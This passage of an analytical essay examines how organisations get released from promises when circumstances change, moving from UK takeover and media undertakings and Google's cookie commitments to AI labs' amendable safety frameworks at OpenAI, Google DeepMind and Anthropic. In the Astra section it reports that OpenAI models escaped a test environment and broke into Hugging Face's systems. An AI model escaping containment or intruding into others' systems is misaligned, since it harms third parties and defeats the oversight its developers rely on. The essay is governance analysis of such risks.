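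A company that has made an intention statement, unlike one that has given an undertaking, can change course without permission. If it does so within 12 months, or another period it has specified, it must consult the Takeover Panel and normally announce its new course and its reasons. A bidder can therefore avoid the need for prior approval by stating an intention instead of giving an undertaking, but shareholders and employees will know from the label that it has not bound itself.

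The Panel's 2014 and 2017 statements explain this procedure but do not describe any company that asked for release. They show what a company would have to prove, but not how skeptical the Panel would be of its evidence.

### *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*

When Rupert Murdoch's News International bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in January 1981, it needed the British government's consent, which the trade secretary gave on conditions. The company, now called News UK, had to publish two separate newspapers with separate editors. Six independent national directors would protect the editors from the owner, and the company could not hire or dismiss an editor without the approval of a majority of them.

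News UK obtained its release in stages. It first asked for changes in January 2019, and that July the government replaced the conditions with undertakings that let the newspapers share journalists. On 1 February 2021, only 18 months later, the company applied to end the undertakings altogether. It claimed that newspaper markets had "changed radically" since 1981 and changed materially again since 2019. Its reasons included falling print sales, mergers among its rivals and the Covid-19 pandemic. It also complained that no competitor had to follow similar rules.

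The decision belonged to the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), who was Nadine Dorries by the time it was made. The statute did not say how she should decide, so she borrowed an approach from the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. As DCMS's *News Corp UK and Ireland Limited* explains, she would ask whether there had been a material change of circumstances and, if so, whether the undertakings were still appropriate or necessary for their purpose.

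Two regulators advised her. The CMA's *Advice to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2021) found that the claimed change in the market was real. Combined sales of national daily and Sunday newspapers fell from more than 35 million copies in 1980 to 9.3 million in 2019. But the CMA also noted that sales had peaked in the 1950s, so the decline was already under way when the company made its promise. Under *Rufo*, a judge would have asked whether the company had anticipated the decline, but the minister's test did not include that question.

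The CMA then looked at what each part of the promise cost. News UK said the expense of the independent directors was enough on its own to justify release. The CMA disagreed. It thought News UK had probably overstated the savings, since the company would still have to pay for audits and board meetings. It also found that the cost of the directors had no material effect on the business. Keeping the newsrooms separate was more expensive, and the CMA concluded that merging them fully could have a material effect on the newspapers' finances. Much of the evidence on costs came from News UK, and the published version leaves out the figures, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion.

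Ofcom, the communications regulator, assessed the risks to accuracy, free expression and the range of opinion in the press. According to DCMS, Ofcom recognised that release from the undertakings could give the owner more influence over the newspapers, but thought on balance that this was unlikely to harm the public interest, because readers had many other sources of news and the newspapers had a commercial reason to protect their reputation. News UK offered to put similar protections into the editors' contracts, which Ofcom considered a good sign but not a firm guarantee.

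The minister announced in November 2021 that she was minded to agree, and asked for comments. The *Notice of release from undertakings* (2022) records that nobody sent any. On 10 February 2022 she released News UK from all its undertakings, including those on independent directors. Her statement in the UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022) said the CMA had concluded that release "would have a significantly positive impact" on the company's finances. The CMA had been more cautious, saying only that merging the newsrooms *could* have a material impact.

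The evidence of change was much stronger for ending the separation of the newsrooms than for removing the directors. A judge applying the second step of *Rufo* might well have ended the first duty and kept the second. The minister had some basis for going further, because Ofcom had found that the directors were no longer essential to the public interest. But that finding was mainly about whether the protection was still needed, and had little to do with the financial pressure News UK emphasised.

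She said that she acted in a "quasi-judicial capacity" and considered only relevant information. The two regulators and the public consultations made it harder for her to decide on political grounds alone. Even so, a minister is not an ideal neutral judge of a request from an owner whose newspapers report on her and her party.

### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Third-party cookies are small files that help advertisers recognise the same person on different websites. Google planned to remove them from its Chrome browser and replace them with new tools, in a project called the Privacy Sandbox. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared that rival advertising businesses would lose the ability to track users while Google kept its own data about them. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google to consult other companies about the new tools, to avoid designing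 them in its own favour, and to let the CMA oversee their development.

In July 2024 Google said it would no longer remove cookies for everyone and would instead ask Chrome users whether to restrict them. The CMA replied that its concerns remained, and began to discuss changing the commitments. In April 2025 Google dropped its plan for a new prompt as well, and on 7 May it asked to be released from the commitments.

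The CMA may by law release a promisor from its commitments on request. Under its guidance, it will generally do so only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its original competition concerns no longer arise. In June it announced that it intended to agree to the release and allowed three weeks for comments. All fifteen respondents opposed the release, but the CMA granted it on 17 October (CMA, 2025).

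Several respondents objected that Google could change its mind again, and four of them pointed out that its public statements did not rule this out. The CMA relied on those statements and on private correspondence in which Google said that it had "no plans" to make material changes to the cookie settings. The CMA noted that it can fine a company for giving it false or misleading information.

The threat of a fine is a good reason to believe what Google said about its plans at the time, but a weaker reason to believe that the plans will last, because a company can truthfully say in April that it has "no plans" and change its mind by December. The CMA did not really dispute this. It said that it had to apply the test to present circumstances, not decide whether similar concerns could ever arise again. If Google revived the project, the CMA could open a new investigation, but that would take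 time. In the original case, eight months passed between the CMA's notice that it intended to accept commitments and its decision to accept them.

The CMA had better evidence for its answer to some respondents' fear that Google would favour its own businesses in the remaining Privacy Sandbox tools, even if cookies stayed. It concluded that the tools were unlikely to affect competition much. It cited its own summary of test results, in which publishers earned materially less with the tools than with cookies, and outside research showing that fewer than 20% of sites had adopted one of them. Google strengthened this argument a week before the decision, when it told the CMA that it would retire several of the tools.

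Google's own decision changed the circumstances in this case, which the Takeover Panel would normally treat as a reason to refuse release. But the Panel worries about companies that make their promises impossible to keep, whereas Google abandoned the conduct that made its promise necessary. A company that does this has a good claim to release, as long as somebody is watching in case it resumes the conduct.

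### What the regulators tested

| | *The Times* undertakings | Google's commitments | Post-offer undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | News UK | Google | The company that gave the undertaking |
| Who decides | A government minister | The CMA | The Takeover Panel |
| Who else has a say | The public, in two consultations, with advice from the CMA and Ofcom | The public, in one consultation | The rule requires no consultation |
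| Time from request to decision | 12 months | 5 months | No set period |
| How the decider tests the change | The CMA analysed the market and the company's costs | The CMA relied on Google's statements about its plans, and on tests and adoption data for its tools | The company must show the Panel that its condition applies |
| Outcome | Full release | Full release | Depends on the condition |

Consultation had little visible effect on either result. Only four people or organizations answered the first request for comments about *The Times*, and none answered the second, although the undertakings were supposed to protect every reader. Google's rivals responded in greater numbers because they had money at stake and understood the technology. They did not change the outcome, but they made the CMA give reasons. Much of its 62-page decision consists of replies to their objections, so anyone who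 wants to challenge the release can see what the CMA assumed.

The CMA also had a small stake in the decision. It released Google partly because monitoring the commitments was a burden on Google, other companies and the CMA itself. A regulator that supervises a promise saves itself work by ending it, whereas a court that rules on a charitable gift usually has less to gain, because the attorney general does most of the supervising.

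Both companies kept their obligations while they waited for approval, and neither seems to have suffered much. News UK ran partly separate newsrooms for another year, and Google continued to report on a project it was winding down. Requiring prior approval would be harder to justify if keeping a promise for five more months could ruin the organization that made it.

A regulator can sometimes start the process without a request from the organization that made the promise. The Competition and Markets Authority has a statutory duty to keep older undertakings and orders under review and consider whether a "change of circumstances" has made any of them inappropriate. It consulted on a group of them until 2 March 2026. Such reviews can end an outdated promise that the organization never challenged, and they let the regulator choose when to look at the evidence.

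## How AI labs' policies decide that conditions have changed

News UK needed a minister's consent to drop its promises about *The Times*, and Google needed a regulator's to drop its commitments on browser cookies. AI labs wrote the exceptions and amendment rules in their own safety policies, and usually kept the power to decide when they apply. How far such a rule restrains a lab depends on what event triggers it, who decides whether that event has happened, what the lab must publish and who can overrule the decision.

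### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company will handle models that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the more dangerous "Critical" level also needs them during development.

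The April 2025 version contains an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area. It set itself these conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
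- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

The case for the exception rests on marginal risk analysis, the argument that a developer's models add little risk beyond what other developers' models already pose. If a careless rival has released a model that helps people build biological weapons, a terrorist can use that model instead. OpenAI's strict safeguards then prevent less harm but still get in the way of legitimate researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause became a main target for critics of the new framework.

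Outsiders could check some of these conditions, because a release is public, other organizations can test the rival's model, and anyone can see whether OpenAI has made an announcement. The risk assessment is much harder to check, because it depends on guesses about who would misuse which model, and OpenAI makes it alone. GovAI points out that a similar escape clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have given that company an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. OpenAI has the same incentive, and its clause works much like a self-judging clause that no court can review.

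The promise to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's may also protect less than it seems to. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 80, most of its competitors between 60 and 70, and one reckless developer releasing a comparable model at 20. The clause compares OpenAI only with the developer that triggered it, so OpenAI could drop to 21 and still satisfy that condition. If the other labs had similar clauses, they could do the same, and the least careful developer would have set the industry's standard. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each lab's reduction raises the baseline risk, so the next lab's reduction will look smaller by comparison.

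### How OpenAI could avoid the conditions

OpenAI might be able to accept weaker safeguards without invoking the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for each release are sufficient, and one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to judge weaker safeguards sufficient in an ordinary release decision, and OpenAI would have no adjustment to acknowledge. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarize it.

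OpenAI could also amend the framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. The four conditions on the adjustment clause do not apply to amendments, so whoever decides could remove those conditions through the ordinary amendment procedure.

The April 2025 revision was an amendment of this kind. OpenAI introduced five criteria for the risks it tracks, concluded that persuasion (using AI to manipulate people's political views, for example) did not meet them, and moved it out of the framework. It published its reasons and pointed to other company policies that would deal with persuasion. The reasons may be good, since the framework is about mass casualties and enormous economic losses, but OpenAI both wrote the criteria and decided which risks met them.

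In each of these cases, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group's participation. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, but the framework gives nobody outside the company that power.

### Astra and the missing Critical standard

In August 2026, problems arose with a different part of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It had put off defining that standard, expecting to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

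In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, a model not involved in that incident, might have Critical cyber capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which increased the computing power used by the monitored work by roughly 20%.

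OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release under the existing framework. It released the model two days later, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how one reads the promise. On a generous reading, the company only suspected that Astra was Critical until 1 September, and by then it had built and publicly described suitable safeguards. On a stricter reading, it should have stopped all work on Astra until it had written down a general standard for the model to meet. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, leans towards the stricter reading. It complains that OpenAI improvised the measures when it needed them, but credits the company with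 recognizing that the framework needed an update.

OpenAI accepted real costs and delays, and none of its announcements about Astra relied on the adjustment clause, so it does not seem to have been trying to escape a burden. However, a promise to halt "until we have specified" a standard ends when the company decides it has specified one. OpenAI could choose the generous reading without having to persuade anyone outside the company.

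A dispute earlier in 2026 raised the same problem. For models with High cyber capability, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intend) among its requirements for large-scale use inside the company. Critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without meeting this requirement. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The framework mentions long-range autonomy where it describes the risk, but not in the list of safeguards, so both readings are possible. According to Not For Private Gain, some critics also claimed that the release broke California's AI safety law.

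OpenAI does not seem to have revised the framework by early November 2026. It said in its August post that it "will evolve" the document but gave no date, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. The April 2025 version was still in force in September, according to Not For Private Gain, and no replacement appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it, so it could have kept that promise by reviewing the framework without changing it.

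### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google's best-known AI pledges had no exception clause. Chief executive Sundar Pichai published a set of AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Pichai wrote that the company was willing to adapt its approach as it learned, but he set no procedure for doing so.

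On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that had no such list. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that governments and other organizations had since published principles of their own. They also described a global competition for AI leadership amid increasingly complex geopolitics. They said democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

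These reasons amount to a changed-circumstances claim, and a judge following *Rufo*, the American case about the Boston jail, would have questioned it. China had published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, eleven months before Google made its pledges. International competition had grown since then, but Google could have foreseen that. Rivalry between states is also a plausible reason to work with democratic armed forces, but a weak reason to drop a promise about surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and Manyika did not discuss the old pledges individually, so a reader cannot tell how they would have answered these objections.

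Google did not need anyone's consent, and no court, regulator or independent panel reviewed its reasons. Human rights organizations criticized the decision, but neither they nor the employees whose protests had helped produce the pledges had a legal right to contest it.

On the same day, Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The update said that Google's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is looser than OpenAI's clause because it does not require a rival to release something dangerous first, and Google did not promise to announce that it was relying on the exception or to stay ahead of its competitors on safety.

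### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, now requires large developers to explain some changes of this kind. It deals with frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from advanced models, so it would not have covered Google's weapons pledge. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow such a framework. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue to impose the law's fines.

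SB 53 does not require anyone to check whether the justification is true. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general could probably sue a lab that justified weaker safeguards by citing a rival's release that never happened. It would be much harder to sue over a claim that the weaker safeguards do not meaningfully increase overall risk, because honest experts could disagree about that. Penalizing a lab for a false justification would not automatically restore the stricter rule.

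The timing also favors the developer, which has 30 days after the change to publish its reasons, so the weaker rule can be in force before the public hears of it. OpenAI took 27 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it. A lab in a hurry could therefore amend its framework, release a model under the new terms and only then explain why. Under the law, a lab that breaks a commitment in its framework risks a fine, but a lab that first removes the commitment and publishes an honest justification on time has complied. A lab that expects to miss a commitment therefore has a good reason to amend it early. Amending it is at least more open than quietly ignoring it, but does little to hold the lab to what it promised.

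New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, including by requiring developers to publish changes to their frameworks and having the state's attorney general enforce the law. The Act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The office could become better at evaluating developers' justifications than an attorney general's staff, but developers do not need its approval to change a framework.

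Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory that updates its safety framework must record how and why in a changelog, and give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines under the Act. It can therefore find out whether a company's reasons for an update are true, but it has no duty to check each one, and the update can take effect before the Commission looks at it.

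All three sets of rules build on the labs' own frameworks, according to GovAI. Lawmakers required such documents, or at least gave companies a strong reason to write them, but mostly left the labs free to amend them.

### OpenAI's second framework

These legal duties apply to whichever document a lab uses to comply with them. OpenAI no longer uses its Preparedness Framework for this purpose. On 28 May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

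The governance framework has a more formal amendment procedure. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates. The company presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes the changes and their justifications within 30 days. The framework doesn't require either body to approve an update before it takes effect.

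Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one. Comparing the two supports much, but not all, of this criticism.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
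| Manipulation of the public | Left to other company policies | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| Response to the highest level of capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Do not deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Testing by outsiders | OpenAI "will" arrange it, if it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
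| Models used only inside the company | Covered if they are significantly more capable | Covered in some cases |
| Exception for a rival's release | Yes | None |

The governance framework covers a broader range of harms because it follows legal definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk. It also has no clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements after a rival's release. But its obligations on OpenAI are weaker, especially during development. The coalition's complaint about outside testing is fair but somewhat overstated, since the older promise also depends on OpenAI's own judgment that testing is necessary and feasible.

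The most important difference is legal. OpenAI has named the governance framework as its framework under SB 53, so it must follow that document or face a fine, and it must justify any material changes to it. If OpenAI weakened only the Preparedness Framework, for instance by dropping the promise to halt development, it could argue that SB 53 required no justification. The attorney general might disagree, particularly if OpenAI had continued to describe the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply. But the promise to halt development, which would be the most burdensome for OpenAI to keep, is in the document with less legal protection. GovAI notes that Anthropic similarly has a separate compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

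There are reasonable arguments for having two documents. Labs might promise less if every voluntary promise became enforceable, and a separate legal framework lets OpenAI try stricter practices without risking a fine each time one proves unworkable. But outsiders then have to treat the stricter practices as OpenAI's current intentions, which it can revise whenever it thinks conditions have changed.

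### The expert panel in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied it with computing power in return for rights to its technology. Those rights did not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, so OpenAI could have ended some of Microsoft's most valuable rights by its own declaration. This arrangement was close to self-certified release. OpenAI later accepted an outside judge of whether it had reached AGI.

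In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fortune reported that Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's models through 2032 whatever the panel decided, but would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods once the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. These terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and gave Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

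This was a form of prior approval, and on paper the panel was more neutral than the decision-makers in any of the labs' safety policies. The companies did not explain publicly how they would choose the experts, what evidence the panel would see or how it would recognize AGI. Experts disagree widely about what the term means, so panel members who already held a firm view could have decided the question before hearing any evidence.

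Microsoft could insist on a panel because its contract gave it valuable rights that OpenAI wanted to renegotiate. It took a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, in the restructured company. The people whom the Preparedness Framework is supposed to protect have no contract with OpenAI and nothing comparable to trade, so nobody could demand a similar panel for the adjustment clause. Experts would probably find it easier to agree on whether a rival had released a dangerous model without safeguards than on whether a system was AGI, so the difficulty of judging the facts does not obviously explain the lack of a panel.

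The companies changed their agreement again in April 2026, before the panel had any public declaration of AGI to verify. OpenAI's revenue-share payments now continue through 2030, subject to a cap, regardless of how far its technology advances. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one. The announced terms gave the panel no role. Tying the payments to a date instead of to AGI removed the main reason to argue about who should declare it. A lab could also put dates in a safety pledge, for example by promising not to loosen a safeguard for two years, but it would have to choose the date without knowing how long the danger would last.

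## Boards and trustees inside the labs

Anthropic's decision to end its pledge to pause is the clearest example of an AI lab ending a safety promise because the world had not developed as it hoped. Its board had to approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The company did not need permission from any outsider. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the trust, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), has more power over individual models but no formal vote on changes to the company's safety policies.

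### How the escape clause grew

The pause pledge in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, had an exception. According to GovAI, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, and AI would help stop it.

Version 2, in October 2024, made the exception much easier to use, because an ordinary competitor could trigger it and no catastrophe had to be near. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and it promised to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

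Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the pledge itself.

| Version | Anthropic's starting point | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | An extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Keep existing safeguards and report on risks, with no general promise to pause | Clear evidence that Anthropic is well ahead, or strong evidence that its competitors have contained the risk |

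Under the old versions of its policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were careless. It now begins with looser requirements and promises to delay a very capable model only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. The promise to delay when it leads is self-judging, because it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

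The old exception would have required some public explanation. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. He recalls in his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that METR wanted any company using an escape clause to explicitly tell its employees, its board and state authorities, and to admit that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it needed the clause, and so avoided having to identify a careless rival or make such an admission.

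### Smaller releases before the large one

Anthropic had already adjusted several promises that it found hard to keep. When it published version 2, it disclosed that it had finished its latest safety tests three days past a three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish a safety margin that version 1 required, and it replaced that requirement with a more general one. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

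In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders, and began applying ASL-3 to its models the same month. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft.

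These explanations are plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing lapses that outsiders might never have found. But in each case the company decided that its own requirement was a poor fit, changed it, and published a note, without needing anyone outside to agree that the requirement was the problem.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

The main argument for version 3.0 is that the overall danger from AI depends on every developer, so one company's restraint may achieve little. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument assumes that a pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. GovAI thinks a pause might have been a credible warning that prompted others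 to act.

Anthropic's central argument for release was a prediction. It wrote that this dilemma "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that sentence in version 3.4 in July.

The announcement of version 3.0 also gave reasons that concerned the present:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.
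- The US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had little traction at the federal level.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which calls its highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible".

A judge following *Rufo*, the Boston jail case, would have asked whether Anthropic expected these problems when it made the pledge. It expected the third, since Anthropic says it recognized from the start that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped governments would be coordinating by the time it needed them. The change in the political climate is a better ground for release, but a company that relies on a hope usually bears the risk that it fails. The judge would also have noticed that version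 2 already had a clause covering careless competitors. In the Canary Wharf case, the lease's existing provisions for the tenant's departure were a strong reason to refuse release.

The timing suggests that at least one obligation was about to apply. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with goals of their own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Anthropic still addressed the risk, publishing a report on the potential for sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as its determination. It had been working on the policy rewrite for about a year, so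 the new model did not prompt the rewrite.

Acting early also gave people time to respond to Anthropic's announcement that it would probably not pause, and Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. If it had waited until a dangerous model was ready, it would have been under far more commercial pressure and might have announced the decision only when it released the model. The European Medicines Agency also claimed release from its lease before the event it was worried about. Its landlords used the time to get a ruling, but the people who relied on Anthropic's pledge had nowhere to seek one.

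### Karnofsky's defense and the replies

Karnofsky relies much less on changed circumstances than Anthropic does. He says weak political support for regulation is old news and the rewrite was mainly about learning from design flaws. He thinks unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea, and he regrets that the original policy so strongly appeared to make them. He thinks both his account and Anthropic's are honest, and that people disagree about what changed because they understood the policy's purpose differently from the start.

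Karnofsky's practical argument is that the old requirements had become unreasonable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach capabilities that called for protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors recruit staff and raise money. He also thought the old policy distorted the company's judgment by giving staff a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, since admitting that it had would force a pause.

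This last argument is persuasive, but it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic could have let an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold, which would have taken the decision away from the people with the incentive to get it wrong. Anthropic instead removed the consequence of crossing one. This makes its risk assessments easier to believe, because less depends on them, but a finding of high risk no longer commits the company to stop.

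In the rest of his case, Karnofsky comes closer to saying that the promise was a mistake. Courts are usually unsympathetic to that argument. Posner held NIPSCO, the Indiana utility, to a contract that had turned out to be a bad bet. But holding a company to a mistaken safety policy is harder to justify if keeping it would make the public less safe.

Many critics replied that the pledge had been the main point of the policy. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the commitment to pause. Some reported that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to change course, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. The two sides argued this question in online comments, without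 the witnesses a court would have heard.

Critics also argued that a company that can revise its promise at any time has not really committed to anything. Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic can do so easily, since he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year of hard work to get it through. That difficulty may well stop careless changes, but the people he had to persuade worked for the company or helped to govern it. Some critics also mentioned the money at stake, because Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. He may be entirely sincere, but the experiments on self-serving judgment suggest that sincerity does little to protect against bias.

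GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They liked the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models every three to six months, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals. But they expected some other companies to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they pointed out that Anthropic would still be setting its own goals and judging its own progress. Their verdict is mostly about whether the new policy is better than the old one. That does little to settle who should have made the decision, because a policy can be an improvement even if the wrong people decided to adopt it.

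### Who approved the change

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board then approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). Versions 3.0 and 3.4 both contain this rule, and earlier versions had a similar one. The trustees can therefore object to a change but cannot veto it.

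Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. This is stricter than California's SB 53, which allows 30 days after a change, but the company can still announce a weaker rule and adopt it on the same day. The policy does not provide for a public consultation like the one before Google's release from its browser commitments.

The announcement of version 3.0 gives the company's reasons at length but mentions neither the board nor the trust. The policy's changelog entry refers readers to that announcement. Neither document records what the trustees advised, whether any of them disagreed, or how the directors tested the prediction about competitors. The trustees may have asked hard questions in private, but outsiders can't tell whether they thought circumstances had changed enough.

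The annual third-party review that Anthropic commissions would not fill this gap, because it covers whether the company followed the policy's main procedures and expressly excludes whether the results were good. If the board voted and consulted the trustees, a reviewer could find that Anthropic had followed its amendment rule even if its reasons for the amendment were weak.

### When the trustees must approve a Risk Report

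The trustees have more say when Anthropic defends a decision by comparing itself with its competitors. Normally, staff draft a Risk Report and collect feedback, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve it. They then send their decision and the report to the board and the LTBT. But if the comparison with competitors, called marginal risk analysis, plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report.

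This clause comes closest in Anthropic's policy to letting someone other than its executives decide on a claim of changed circumstances. If a rival releases a dangerous model and Anthropic argues that its own model now adds little risk, the trustees can refuse. The clause's wording has not changed since version 3.0.

A weakness of the requirement to involve the trustees is that the policy doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk analysis played a major role. The decision seems to fall to the two executives, because they judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy. Suppose they conclude that a new model poses a serious risk, that two competitors' models pose the same risk, and that the new model would greatly help medical research. They could honestly attribute their decision mainly to the medical benefits, which would let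 them approve the report alone, or mainly to the competitors' models, which would require them to involve the trustees.

Anthropic handled a similar problem differently elsewhere in the policy. A Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust thinks it is, so the trustees can trigger the consequences themselves. The same approach would have worked for marginal risk.

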